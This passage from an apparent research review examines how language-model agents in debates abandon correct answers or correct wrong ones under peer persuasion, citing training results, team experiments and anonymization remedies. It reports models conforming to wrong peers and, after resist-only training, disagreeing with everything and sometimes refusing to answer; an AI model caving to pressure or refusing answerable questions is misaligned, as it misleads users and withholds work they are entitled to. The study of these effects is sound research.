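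The test used conversations on new trivia questions, in which the tested model had to reply as one of two agents. In half of them, that agent had given the right answer and its partner argued for a wrong one; in the other half, the agent was wrong and its partner argued for the right answer. Each cell shows the share of right answers lost, then the share of wrong answers corrected.

| Model | Untrained | Trained to resist | Trained on the mixture |
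|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.7%, 65.6% | 35.3%, 22.4% | 47.0%, 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9%, 59.2% | 45.3%, 19.4% | 38.3%, 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 45.5%, 61.5% | 49.3%, 13.7% | 19.6%, 68.7% |

Training models only to resist persuasion sharply reduced corrections in all three. After balanced training, the 70B model lost fewer than half as many right answers as before and corrected slightly more wrong ones, so its ratio of corrections to losses rose from 1.4 to 3.5. Mistral-7B corrected somewhat fewer wrong answers, but its ratio also rose, from 0.9 to 1.3.

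The trained models seem to have relied on their existing knowledge. For Llama-3.1-8B, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict 96% of its decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it gave the current answer and the alternative. How confident each message sounded made no significant difference. This is the selective stubbornness described earlier, and it should fail in the same way on misconceptions the model shares.

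The test conversations came from the same process as the training examples, and the first answer in them often hadn't come from the tested model. The rates may therefore differ in a live debate.

### Stubborn and agreeable teammates

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested the trained models in live discussions, though they report accuracy and not flips in each direction. They paired Llama-3.1-70B with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions. The models answered separately, then took turns reading each other's answers and revising their own. When the untrained 70B model went first, it often adopted the weaker model's mistakes. Having it go first instead of second lowered the team's accuracy by an amount equal to 82% of the gap between the two models' accuracies.

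When the 70B model had learned only to accept, the order still lowered accuracy by 51% of that difference. When it had learned only to resist, the team did badly in either order, partly because the model disagreed with everything and sometimes refused to answer. Pairing a firm agent with a flexible one therefore helps only if the firm agent holds to right answers. With balanced training, the order lowered accuracy by 18% of the difference, and the team averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 71.7% for the untrained pair.

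The benefit was narrower on StrategyQA. The untrained pair scored 78.5% when the weaker model went first and 73.2% when the stronger one did. With the trained 70B model, the scores were 77.7% and 78.5%. Training removed the drop in accuracy when the stronger model went first, but it did not raise the best score.

A dissenter's value also depends on whether it is right. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiments, four unanimous wrong peers led models to adopt the wrong answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly. When one of the four gave the correct answer instead, the rate fell to 15.3%. When the dissenter gave a different wrong answer, the share of correct answers that models kept rose by only 1.5 points, which could be chance. A wrong dissenter in an otherwise correct group lowered the correction rate by 3.7 points. An agent instructed always to disagree will therefore do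 some harm whenever the majority is right.

### Hiding who wrote an answer

Hao and colleagues list anonymization among the remedies researchers have examined. Batra and colleagues and Kumaran and colleagues found that models favour text marked as their own, so removing those labels should make agents more likely to abandon both correct and wrong answers. Researchers would need to count flips in both directions to tell which effect is larger.

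The label on a peer's evidence also affects how often models correct themselves. Before any training, Ma and colleagues gave models the same correct note, labeled either as a reference or as the user's own opinion. The opinion label reduced corrections by 7 to 15 points, depending on the model. If it also weakens the influence of false notes, it would protect right answers while reducing corrections, but the experiment included no false notes.
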